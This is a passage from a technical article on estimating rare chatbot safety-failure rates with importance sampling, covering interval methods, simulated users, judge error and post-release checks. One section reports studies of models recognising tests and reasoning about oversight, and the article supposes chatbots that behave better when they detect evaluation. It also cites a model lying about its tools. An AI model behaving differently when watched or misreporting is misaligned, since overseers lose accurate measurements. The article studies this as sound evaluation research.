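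**Repeated runs.** If independent runs disagree by more than their standard errors, something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs can miss the same rare event. *Iterative Unalignment* constructs a comparison in which the worse of two estimators looks better if its rare, large overestimates don't occur in about a hundred repetitions. Runs with different proposals are a stronger check, but only if at least one covers what the others miss.

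### An error that every check misses

In the three-group example, suppose replies to ordinary histories fail once in 100,000 instead of once in a million. Then μ is about 2.1 in 100,000, and ordinary histories account for 47% of the failures. The tester doesn't know this and runs 10,000 tests under the intuitive plan: 1,000 on ordinary histories, 3,000 on distressed users and 6,000 on crises.

There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary histories fails. The tester expects 60 failures in crisis histories and 0.3 among distressed users, so the most common result is about 60 crisis failures and no others. The estimate is then 1.0 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.13 in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.25 in 100,000, well below the true rate.

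The checks give no cause for alarm:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Average weight | 1.00 |
| Effective sample size, all draws | 1,022 of 10,000 |
| Effective sample size, failures | 60 of 60 |
| Largest share of the estimate from one failure | 1.7% |
| Pareto shape | No tail to fit: the 300 largest weights are all 9.89 |
| Ten independent runs | 90% chance that none contains an ordinary failure |

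A low effective sample size over all draws does not necessarily mean the estimate is poor. Here it is only a tenth of the number of tests, but it would be the same if ordinary histories never failed, and in that case the estimate would be fine.

No other statistic computed from the results can solve this problem. Suppose a second chatbot never fails in ordinary histories but is otherwise identical to the first. In 99% of evaluations, the first chatbot has no failures in ordinary histories, and its results then follow exactly the same distribution as the second chatbot's. Any check based on the results can therefore flag the first chatbot at most one percentage point more often than the second, even though the first fails almost twice as often.

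In the remaining 1% of evaluations, an ordinary history produces a failure. That one reply makes up 99% of the estimate, which rises to 100 in 100,000, about 48 times the true rate. The effective sample size among failures drops to 1.02. The checks therefore indicate a problem only when the sample includes a failure that the other evaluations miss. If a tester discards the reply as an outlier, the estimate is again too low.

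If this evaluation plan were repeated many times, its 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 12% of the time. By the rule of three, the 1,000 ordinary replies without failures show only that the failure rate among ordinary histories is below 0.3%, a limit 300 times the rate assumed here.

### How large the sample would have to be

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for when a weighted estimate of a rare event can be trusted. They consider a series of problems in which the event may become rarer while the number of tests n grows. The ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to 1 if and only if

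w / (nμ) → 0

where w is the weight of a failure drawn at random from real use. In practice, almost all real failures need a weight, divided by μ, that is small compared with the number of tests. Under plain sampling every weight is 1, so the condition is that n be much larger than 1/μ.

In the example, the 47% of real failures that occur in ordinary histories have a weight of 9.89. Dividing this weight by μ gives about 473,000, so the test needs several times that many replies rather than 10,000.

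The formula G/μ, from Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, is unreliable here because it requires the log weights of failures to stay close to their average, and the weights of ordinary and crisis failures differ by a factor of about 6,000. The formula averages the logarithms of the weights, so the tiny weights of the crisis failures offset the large weights of the ordinary ones, and the resulting threshold is about 5,600 tests. Beh and colleagues address this problem by using the distribution of the weights instead of the average of their logarithms.

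They also point out that the expected number of failures in the test must be large, since the estimate could otherwise be zero. This is not enough, because a tester in the example can collect 60 failures and still miss half of μ.

A tester cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on failures they may not have seen. But they can use it when planning by assuming a failure rate that would matter for the ordinary group, calculating w/μ, and seeing whether the budget is large enough.

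### Underestimation in tests of driving systems

Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) call it undetected under-estimation and prove that it can occur even when the input is a single number from a standard normal distribution and the system fails if that number is very high or very low. In their example, the tester knows only about the high failures and centres the proposal on them.

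For example, suppose the system fails when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −3, and the tester samples from a normal distribution with the same variance centred at 4. The true failure rate is about 138 in 100,000, but the estimate will be about 3.2 in 100,000 because a draw falls below −3 only about once in a trillion times. With 10,000 draws, the reported standard error is only about 2% of the estimate, so the estimate looks precise even though it omits 98% of the failures.

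Arief and colleagues also tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region, and its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was usually below 5%. The method did well with two bell curves. Multilevel splitting, which needs no proposal, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

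When Arief and colleagues tested a car following a human driver, nobody knew the true crash rate. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve and splitting both gave stable estimates. Arief and colleagues concluded that these estimates were too low, and their only evidence was that a richer mixture of 64 bell curves and a modified version of their own method both gave higher ones. Running several proposals is useful mainly because a higher estimate from one can expose an error in the others, but agreement between them doesn't prove that any is right.

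Arief and colleagues respond by estimating an upper bound instead of the failure rate μ itself. Their "relaxed efficiency certificate" sets a small limit on the probability that the estimate falls below μ by more than a chosen fraction, but allows it to exceed μ by any amount. They also require the number of tests to grow only slowly as failures get rarer.

To get such a bound, they assume that failures are monotone, meaning that if a set of inputs causes a failure, making any of them more extreme also causes one. A single safe test then proves that every less extreme combination is safe. They treat everything that no safe test has ruled out as a possible failure. They then simplify the border of this region with a neural network that may only enlarge it, and use importance sampling to estimate the region's probability. A poor network makes the bound looser but still valid. In the two-dimensional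 example, the bound was always above the true rate.

Conversations don't meet this assumption. A longer or more distressed conversation is not always riskier, and one safe reply doesn't show that the same history will always get a safe reply, let alone that a milder history will. Arief and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs. A chatbot tester can still follow their principle of counting anything the test has not ruled out as a possible failure. For the ordinary group in the example, that means using the upper limit of 0.3% instead of the observed zero.

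### Intervals for weighted estimates

A normal confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. It works when many failures contribute similar amounts. When a few failures have most of the total weight, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally much too high. The standard error rises and falls with the estimate, so the intervals are narrowest when the estimate is too low.

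A larger test doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the tester in the example runs a million tests instead of 10,000, still in the proportions 10/30/60. The expected number of ordinary failures is then 1, and there is a 37% chance of none. If none occur, the estimate is about 1.1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 2%, which is more misleading than the smaller test's result. The 95% intervals contain the true rate about 63% of the time.

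A normal interval has zero width when no failures are observed, so *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses an exact binomial interval for any combination of model and template that had no failures. After a million draws without a failure, the upper limit of the 99% interval is 5.3 in a million. This method requires every draw to count equally, so it does not apply directly to weighted results.

To compute a bootstrap interval, the tester redraws the results many times with replacement, recalculates the estimate each time, and reports the range that contains most of the recalculated values. This captures some of the asymmetry that a normal interval ignores. If the million tests contain one ordinary failure, the normal interval runs from 0.15 to 4.0 in 100,000 and the bootstrap interval from about 1.1 to 4.1. The bootstrap interval's lower end is more sensible, because the crisis failures alone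 establish a rate of about 1 in 100,000. But redrawing cannot produce a kind of failure that did not occur in the test. If several replies come from the same conversation or user, the tester should redraw whole conversations or users, or the interval will be too narrow.

If all histories in a group (stratum) have the same weight, the tester can calculate an exact binomial upper limit on each group's failure rate, multiply it by the group's share of real use, and add the results. With three groups, each limit needs about 98.3% confidence for the total to hold with 95% confidence. A group with no observed failures still adds to the total upper limit.

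**Bounded-weight intervals.** If the weights vary within groups but cannot exceed a known limit W, the tester can use a bound from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, who test control systems such as adaptive cruise control. They use a defensive mixture, so W = 1/λ. With a probability of at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

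where V is the sample variance of the weighted results wᵢYᵢ. The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that the test happened not to contain. At 95% confidence, it is about 8.6W/n.

For the typical result in the example, with 60 crisis failures among 10,000 tests and no others, the methods give very different upper limits:

| Method | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 |
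| Bootstrap | 1.2 |
| Stratum-wise | 410 |
| Bounded-weight | 850 |
| Plain sampling, 10,000 replies without a failure | 30 |

The true rate is 2.1. The normal and bootstrap limits are wrong, and the stratum-wise and bounded-weight limits are right but of little practical use. Plain sampling, which has an 81% chance of producing no failures here, supports a much stronger guarantee than the targeted test because it includes 9,890 ordinary histories instead of 1,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests when the tester has good reason, from another source, to believe that ordinary histories hardly ever fail.

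The bounded-weight limit becomes competitive in large tests. In the experiments of Dietrich and colleagues on a car braking behind another, the gap between this limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for the plain-sampling limit shrank in proportion to 1/√n. But with W = 2 and an otherwise perfect proposal, the bounded-weight limit is lower than the plain-sampling limit only when n is above about 110/μ, and a plain sample of that size would already contain about 110 failures.

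A tester can therefore report both an estimate with a normal or bootstrap interval, which assumes that the test covered all the important kinds of failure, and a stratum-wise or bounded-weight limit, which does not require that assumption. In the example, the limits are several hundred times the estimate, so the result depends heavily on the assumption.

### Testing the method on known answers

The best evidence for a method comes from problems where the true failure rate is known, because a single evaluation cannot show what it missed. A tester can run the whole procedure, including the pilot and the choice of proposal, many times on such a problem and count how often the interval contains the true rate.

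A tester can check a weighted estimate against plain sampling on failures common enough to count. Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 200,000 plain replays would contain about 400 such failures, enough to estimate the rate to within 5%. The tester could then check whether a weighted sample of 10,000 gives the same answer. With a graded score, the tester could also raise the threshold for a failure in steps and compare the two methods until plain sampling finds too few failures. *Iterative Unalignment* varied the cutoff of its profanity classifier in a similar way.

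Good results on common failures may not carry over to rare ones. Minor lies about tools could occur in many kinds of conversations, while a rare and severe failure could depend on a particular sequence of events that the proposal distribution never produces.

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the tester can try all of them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* did this for its mathematics templates, so its reference rate accounted for every failure-prone version. A provider could do the same with a pool of logged histories by replaying each one several times and treating the pool as if it represented all real use.

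The weak point is that the study's reference rates rely on a small number of stored answers. If a model answers a question wrongly once in 1,000 attempts, 16 stored answers will probably all be correct. The reference rate will then miss the same rare replies as the evaluation. Enumeration is therefore a good test of how well a method covers the inputs, but not of how well it handles rare replies.

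A tester can also check the estimate by planting failures at a known rate. A small program between the chatbot and the tester replaces the chatbot's reply with a prepared bad one whenever the history meets a chosen condition, such as a mention of a certain city after the twentieth turn. The tester searches the log to find how often the condition occurs, which gives the true rate of the planted failure. The people who design the proposal must not know the condition.

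Planting many different failures shows how rare a failure can be before the test is likely to miss it. Suppose someone plants 20 failures in the example's ordinary histories, each triggered by a different 1 in 1,000 histories. The intuitive plan, with its 1,000 ordinary tests, should find about 13 of them. If each trigger instead occurs in 1 history in 100,000, the plan has an 82% chance of finding none. A planted-failure test reveals this limit before the real evaluation, which inspecting the weights cannot do. However, the test covers only the kinds of conditions that somebody thought to plant, so real failures may be harder to find.

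### What a published estimate should disclose

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* is DNV's article on the method of Dietrich and colleagues, one of whom works there. It stresses that such a bound holds only if the test setup resembles the real system, the assumed frequencies match real use, and the statistical conditions behind the bound are met. DNV argues that evidence that depends on assumptions is still valuable if those assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge.

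A breakdown by group is the most useful disclosure for a reweighted failure rate. For the typical result in the example, it would look like this, with separate 95% upper limits for each group:

| Group | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Part of estimate, per 100,000 | Upper limit, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 296 |
| Distressed | 1.0% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
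| Crisis | 0.1% | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In this table, the estimate comes entirely from crisis histories, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the ordinary ones. More tests of ordinary histories would therefore help most.

The report should also state where the deployment frequencies come from, which period and users they cover, and which conversations the tester left out. It should explain how the tester chose the proposal, whether they fixed it before the final draws, and whether the estimate includes any pilot results. If the tester clipped, smoothed or normalised the weights, or removed any failure as an outlier, the report should also give the estimate without that step.

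Readers also need the largest possible weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the most heavily weighted failure, and how each interval was calculated. Results on problems with known answers should include those where the method did badly, because a success rate based only on selected cases can hide the kind of miss described here. Even if the conversations must stay private, the provider can usually publish each test's group, weight and label. Outsiders could then recalculate the estimate with other deployment frequencies or a different interval.

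## Errors that reweighting cannot correct

Running more tests reduces the random error of a reweighted estimate. It doesn't remove the bias that arises if the assumed deployment frequencies are wrong, the test conversations are unrealistic, the judge mislabels replies, or the chatbot behaves differently because it recognises a test. With any of these errors, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value as the number of tests grows.

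### Wrong deployment frequencies

In the three-group example, crisis histories make up 0.1% of real use and μ is 1.2 in 100,000. If their true share is 0.3%, with the extra 0.2% taken from ordinary histories, μ is 3.2 in 100,000, even though the failure rate within each group is unchanged. An error in a group's share changes μ in proportion to the group's failure rate. Moving 0.1% of use from the ordinary group to the crisis group adds 1 in 100,000 to μ, while moving it to the distressed group adds only 1 in 10 million.

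A provider can get the share of each kind of history wrong even if it counts its logs perfectly. Suppose crisis histories make up 0.1% of the traffic it may analyse, but it may not analyse a tenth of all traffic, such as temporary chats. If 2% of that excluded traffic concerns a crisis, the overall share is 0.29%. Williams and colleagues point out that frequencies also shift with seasons, world events and new features.

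Forecasts from public data can be much less accurate. When Sheahan and Carroll forecast failure rates from WildChat, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. They also note that people who agreed to publish their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

A tester should therefore report a range. For each group, they choose a low and a high share that are both plausible, for example from the lowest and highest weeks in the log plus an allowance for excluded traffic. They then recalculate the estimate for each combination, which takes no new tests. For the three-group example, the results per 100,000 replies might look like this:

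| Crisis share | Distressed share 0.5% | Distressed share 1% | Distressed share 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.3% | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.40 |

Most of the spread comes from the crisis share, so that frequency should be measured more carefully. To include sampling error, the tester calculates a confidence interval for each combination and reports the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. It also helps to know the break-even crisis share. If the provider accepts at most 2 failures in 100,000 replies, the chatbot exceeds that limit once crisis histories make up more than 0.18% of use.

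The table assumes that the mix of histories within each group is right. A cruder range allows for errors in that mix too. If no history is more than three times as common or as rare as the tester assumed, μ lies between one third of the estimate and three times it, apart from sampling error. This range doesn't cover histories that the tester left out.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

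Simulated conversations can be unrealistic even when each type occurs at the right frequency. Several recent studies compared real and simulated users on the same tasks and found that simulated users are generally easier to deal with.

The largest of these comparisons used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customer service while a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and seldom blamed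 the agent when something went wrong.

Zhou and colleagues combined such measures into a realism score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to avoid the known differences made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that a good average can hide large errors. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o as the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. This made the average simulated success rate 50% by design. The average with participants from the United States was close, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks where it had always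 failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance may explain part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes.

The average gap per difficulty level was 15.1 percentage points. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulated test could therefore be less accurate for some groups of users than for others, whatever weights the tester uses.

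Both studies asked people to act out an assigned task. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 1,000 real chatbot conversations, including 62 about mental health, and had seven simulators pursue the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that relied on prompting averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, disclosed more about themselves than real users did and gave more positive feedback. The seventh, UserLM (Naous and colleagues, 2025), was trained on real users' messages. It was closer to real users on most measures, but it wrote only 90 words per conversation and did not reproduce how users' expressed sadness varies by topic. The dataset's WildChat conversations came from WildChat's non-toxic subset, so the comparison provides little evidence about the kinds of user a safety test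 would oversample.

Asking a language model whether the simulated users seem realistic is a poor substitute for such comparisons. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents in multi-turn dialogue, a model judge gave simulated users a quality score of 0.851 and human-written reference dialogues 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes the gap largely to longer dialogues and more elaborate wording, and warns against treating it as proof that the simulated users are more human.

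None of these studies measured safety failures, so the direction of the error in μ is uncertain. If simulated users in a crisis are easier to understand than real ones, and the chatbot therefore fails with 0.5% of them instead of 1%, the estimate in the three-group example falls from 1.2 to 0.7 in 100,000. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might fail more often with simulated users who are warm and trusting.

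A provider can check whether simulated and real histories produce failures at the same rate by comparing them in the risky groups, where failures are common enough to count. If it tests 6,000 simulated crisis histories and replays 6,000 real ones, failure rates of 0.5% and 1% would produce about 30 and 60 failures, a difference too large to explain by chance. Outside testers can follow Zhou and colleagues' advice to have people repeat a small part of the simulated test, although people acting out a crisis are also simulating one.

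### Histories that contain an older model's replies

Replayed histories record real users talking to an older model. Suppose a user hints at despair, the old chatbot gives a helpline number, and the user changes the subject. The new chatbot might have asked a question instead, and the user might have told it much more. Replay tests how the new chatbot continues after the helpline number, but not how it would respond to the user's answer to its question.

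Williams and colleagues therefore describe replay as a single-turn approximation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This result is reassuring for the fairly common failures they tracked, but less so for rare failures that build up over many turns.

In principle, the tester could correct for the old model's replies by multiplying each history's weight by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's probability for each earlier reply. The probabilities of the users' messages cancel, but even a few replies contain hundreds of tokens, so the product would soon approach zero for most histories. The log also contains almost no replies that only the new model would write.

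Users also adapt between conversations. They may bring harder tasks to a more capable model, or return more often to one they find comforting. OpenAI calls this shift a major concern, and weights based only on old logs cannot account for it. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 32.1. Adaptation could explain the gap, but so could an unrealistic replay environment.

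### False alarms from the judge

If the true failure rate is 1.2 in 100,000, even a judge that wrongly labels only 0.1% of harmless replies as failures will inflate the estimated failure rate to about 101 in 100,000, or 84 times the true rate.

Importance sampling doesn't reduce the problem, because the weights return false alarms to their real frequency just as they do real failures. With 10,000 tests under the 10/30/60 plan, the tester should expect ten false alarms, with very different effects on the estimate:

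| Group | Tests | Expected false alarms | Effect of each, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1 | 98.9 |
| Distressed | 3,000 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Crisis | 6,000 | 6 | 0.017 |

One false alarm on an ordinary history adds 9.9 in 10,000 to the estimate, more than 80 times the true rate μ. The chance of at least one such false alarm is 63%. Even if there are none, false alarms in the other two groups raise the estimate to about 2.2 in 100,000, nearly twice μ.

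Missed failures distort the estimate less. If the judge detects 80% of failures in every group, the estimate is 20% too low. The error is larger if the judge misses one kind of failure completely.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

The standard correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and f its false-positive rate. The share of replies that it labels as failures is then

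p = s·r + f·(1 − r)

where r is the true failure rate. Solving for r gives

r = (p − f)/(s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges. The tester estimates s and f by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a calibration sample.

For example, suppose s is 80%, f is 0.1%, and the crisis group has a true failure rate of 1%. The judge labels 0.9% of the replies as failures, and the formula corrects this to 1%.

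Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the calibration sample. With failures as the positive class, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of judged replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and failing replies that people labelled. The method works well for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

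For ordinary histories, which have a failure rate of one in a million in the example, the middle term makes the correction useless. Measuring an f of 0.1% with a standard error of one in a million would require human labels for about a billion harmless replies. Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. For the judge in this example, the failure rate must be above about 0.2%, even with unlimited judged replies. Of the three groups, only the crisis group meets this condition.

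*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the denominator s − f, known as Youden's J, before trusting a correction, because a low value makes the corrected rate unstable. But a judge with a high J can still greatly overstate the rate of rare failures. The judge above overstates μ 84-fold even though its J is 0.80, higher than any of the eight values Fiedler reports for mathematics and biology questions.

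The mix of histories in the calibration sample also has to match the mix behind the estimate it corrects. Lee and colleagues' correction remains valid when failures are more common in one sample than in the other, as in a tilted test, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether the reply is a failure. Suppose f is 0.01% for ordinary histories, 0.1% for distressed users and 0.5% for crises. It then averages about 0.011% in deployment but 0.33% in a calibration sample with the 10/30/60 proportions. Subtracting 0.33% from a weighted rate of about 0.013% gives a negative failure rate. The tester should therefore correct each group separately or weight the calibration sample as well.

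Reusing a calibration sample for a new version of the chatbot is risky for the same reason. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value.

### Checking the heaviest failures first

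For rare failures, having people read the replies that the judge flagged is more practical. In the example, a judge that catches 80% of failures would flag about 58 of the 10,000 replies, 48 of them correctly. One person could read all 58 in a day, and discarding the false alarms would remove nearly all the upward bias.

The reader should start with flagged ordinary replies, which have by far the highest weights. If there are too many to read, the tester can draw flagged replies with probability proportional to their weights, then divide each confirmed failure's contribution by its probability of being checked.

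Checking only flagged replies can only lower the estimate. The tester also needs reviewers to read some of the replies that the judge passed, again with priority for high weights, since a missed failure in an ordinary history matters as much as a false alarm. The tester has to set the rule for what counts as a failure beforehand and use the same rule for every weight. Otherwise, reviewers may find reasons to dismiss a single reply that would ruin the result.

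Human readers also disagree and make mistakes, and a second judge from the same developer may make the same mistakes as the first. Sheahan and Carroll, who used an OpenAI model to compare 15 models from four companies, acknowledge that it might favour OpenAI's. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Models that recognise tests

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. The test then measures the wrong r(h), and neither the weights nor the judge's labels will reveal the error.

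Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare how much real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional evaluations look like tests to GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and classified it as real use or a test. In the second, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In the third, a monitor searched for any reasoning about oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

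| Measure | Real use | Replay | Alignment evaluations | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real conversations were mainly school assignments and people trying out what the model could do. Recognising a test when asked also differs from thinking about it unprompted. The classifier identified 99.9% of problems from a mathematics competition as tests, but the model never mentioned an alignment evaluation while solving them.

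The result strongly supports replay over traditional evaluations, with two limits. GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new model notices that the earlier replies in a history are not its own. The researchers also sampled the histories uniformly. If crisis histories made up 0.1% of the sample and GPT-5.2 had recognised every one as a test, the overall rate would have risen by at most 0.1 percentage points. The 5% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how often GPT-5.2 recognises as tests the histories that importance sampling would favour.

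Oversampling real histories may be safe because the chatbot processes one conversation at a time, so it can't detect that the test contains too many crises. Some real crisis conversations may look like tests to it, but that doesn't bias the estimate as long as they look just as much like tests in deployment. Replay does bias the estimate if it adds cues, such as an outdated search result, that are more common in risky histories. A provider could check for this bias by repeating the classification within each group, which doesn't require any failures.

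Tilted synthetic histories are more worrying. The long, tidy and polite messages of simulated users might let the chatbot recognize that it is being tested, and instructing those users to act distressed could make the messages even more artificial. The experiment doesn't resolve this question either, because its traditional evaluations were benchmark tasks and constructed alignment scenarios, not ordinary conversations with a user simulator.

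The error can be large. Suppose the chatbot fails in 1% of real crisis histories and 1% of synthetic ones it doesn't recognise as tests, but in only 0.1% of those it does recognise. If it recognises 90% of the synthetic histories, the measured failure rate for crises is 0.19%, and the estimate of μ falls from 1.2 to about 0.4 in 100,000.

### Comparing the estimate with rates after release

Once the chatbot is in use, the provider can sample its real conversations and compare the failure rate with the estimate. The users, their frequencies and the chatbot's replies are then all real. A large gap shows that something was wrong, and three further comparisons help to locate the cause:

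1. Compare each group's share of real use with the assumed share. A difference reveals wrong deployment frequencies.
2. Compare the failure rates within each group. A difference points to unrealistic histories, a faulty test environment or a model that recognised the test.
3. Replay the new conversations with the same model, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. If the replay matches the real failure rate, the old or simulated histories were probably at fault. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the environment or recognition of the test.

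All three comparisons can fail to reveal judge error if the provider uses the same judge before and after release, as Williams and colleagues did. If the true failure rate was 1.2 in 100,000 replies before release, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 101 replies in 100,000. If the true rate then rose to 3.2 in 100,000, the judge would flag only about 103, and the forecast would look excellent. People therefore have to check flagged replies from both samples.

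Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from 7 to 21 days after release, which is too early to capture habits that users develop over months. But providers change system prompts and safeguards while a model is in use, which complicates later measurements.

A post-release sample is usually too small to test the estimate for very rare failures. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 conversations. With one reply from each, a failure rate of 1.2 in 100,000 would produce about eight failures and a rate of 3.2 in 100,000 would produce about 22, so the sample is large enough to distinguish them. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the sample would contain no failures 93% of the time. But a sample with no failures is compatible with any rate up to about 4 in a million, so a forecast of 1 in 10 million could be 40 times too low and go undetected.

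The provider can also oversample after release, by scoring real conversations for risk and judging the high-scoring ones more often. The provider doesn't need to replay these conversations, because the deployed chatbot has already written the replies. In a log of 100 million replies, the provider could use a good risk score to find most of the failures that occur once in 10 million replies. But if the provider uses the same score before and after release, both estimates can miss the same kinds of failure and agree for that reason. User complaints and incident reports can reveal some of these failures because they don't depend on the score, but they include only failures that someone noticed.

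The comparison is also limited to models that the provider releases. If a high estimate leads the provider to cancel a release or add safeguards first, nobody learns how often the original version would have failed.
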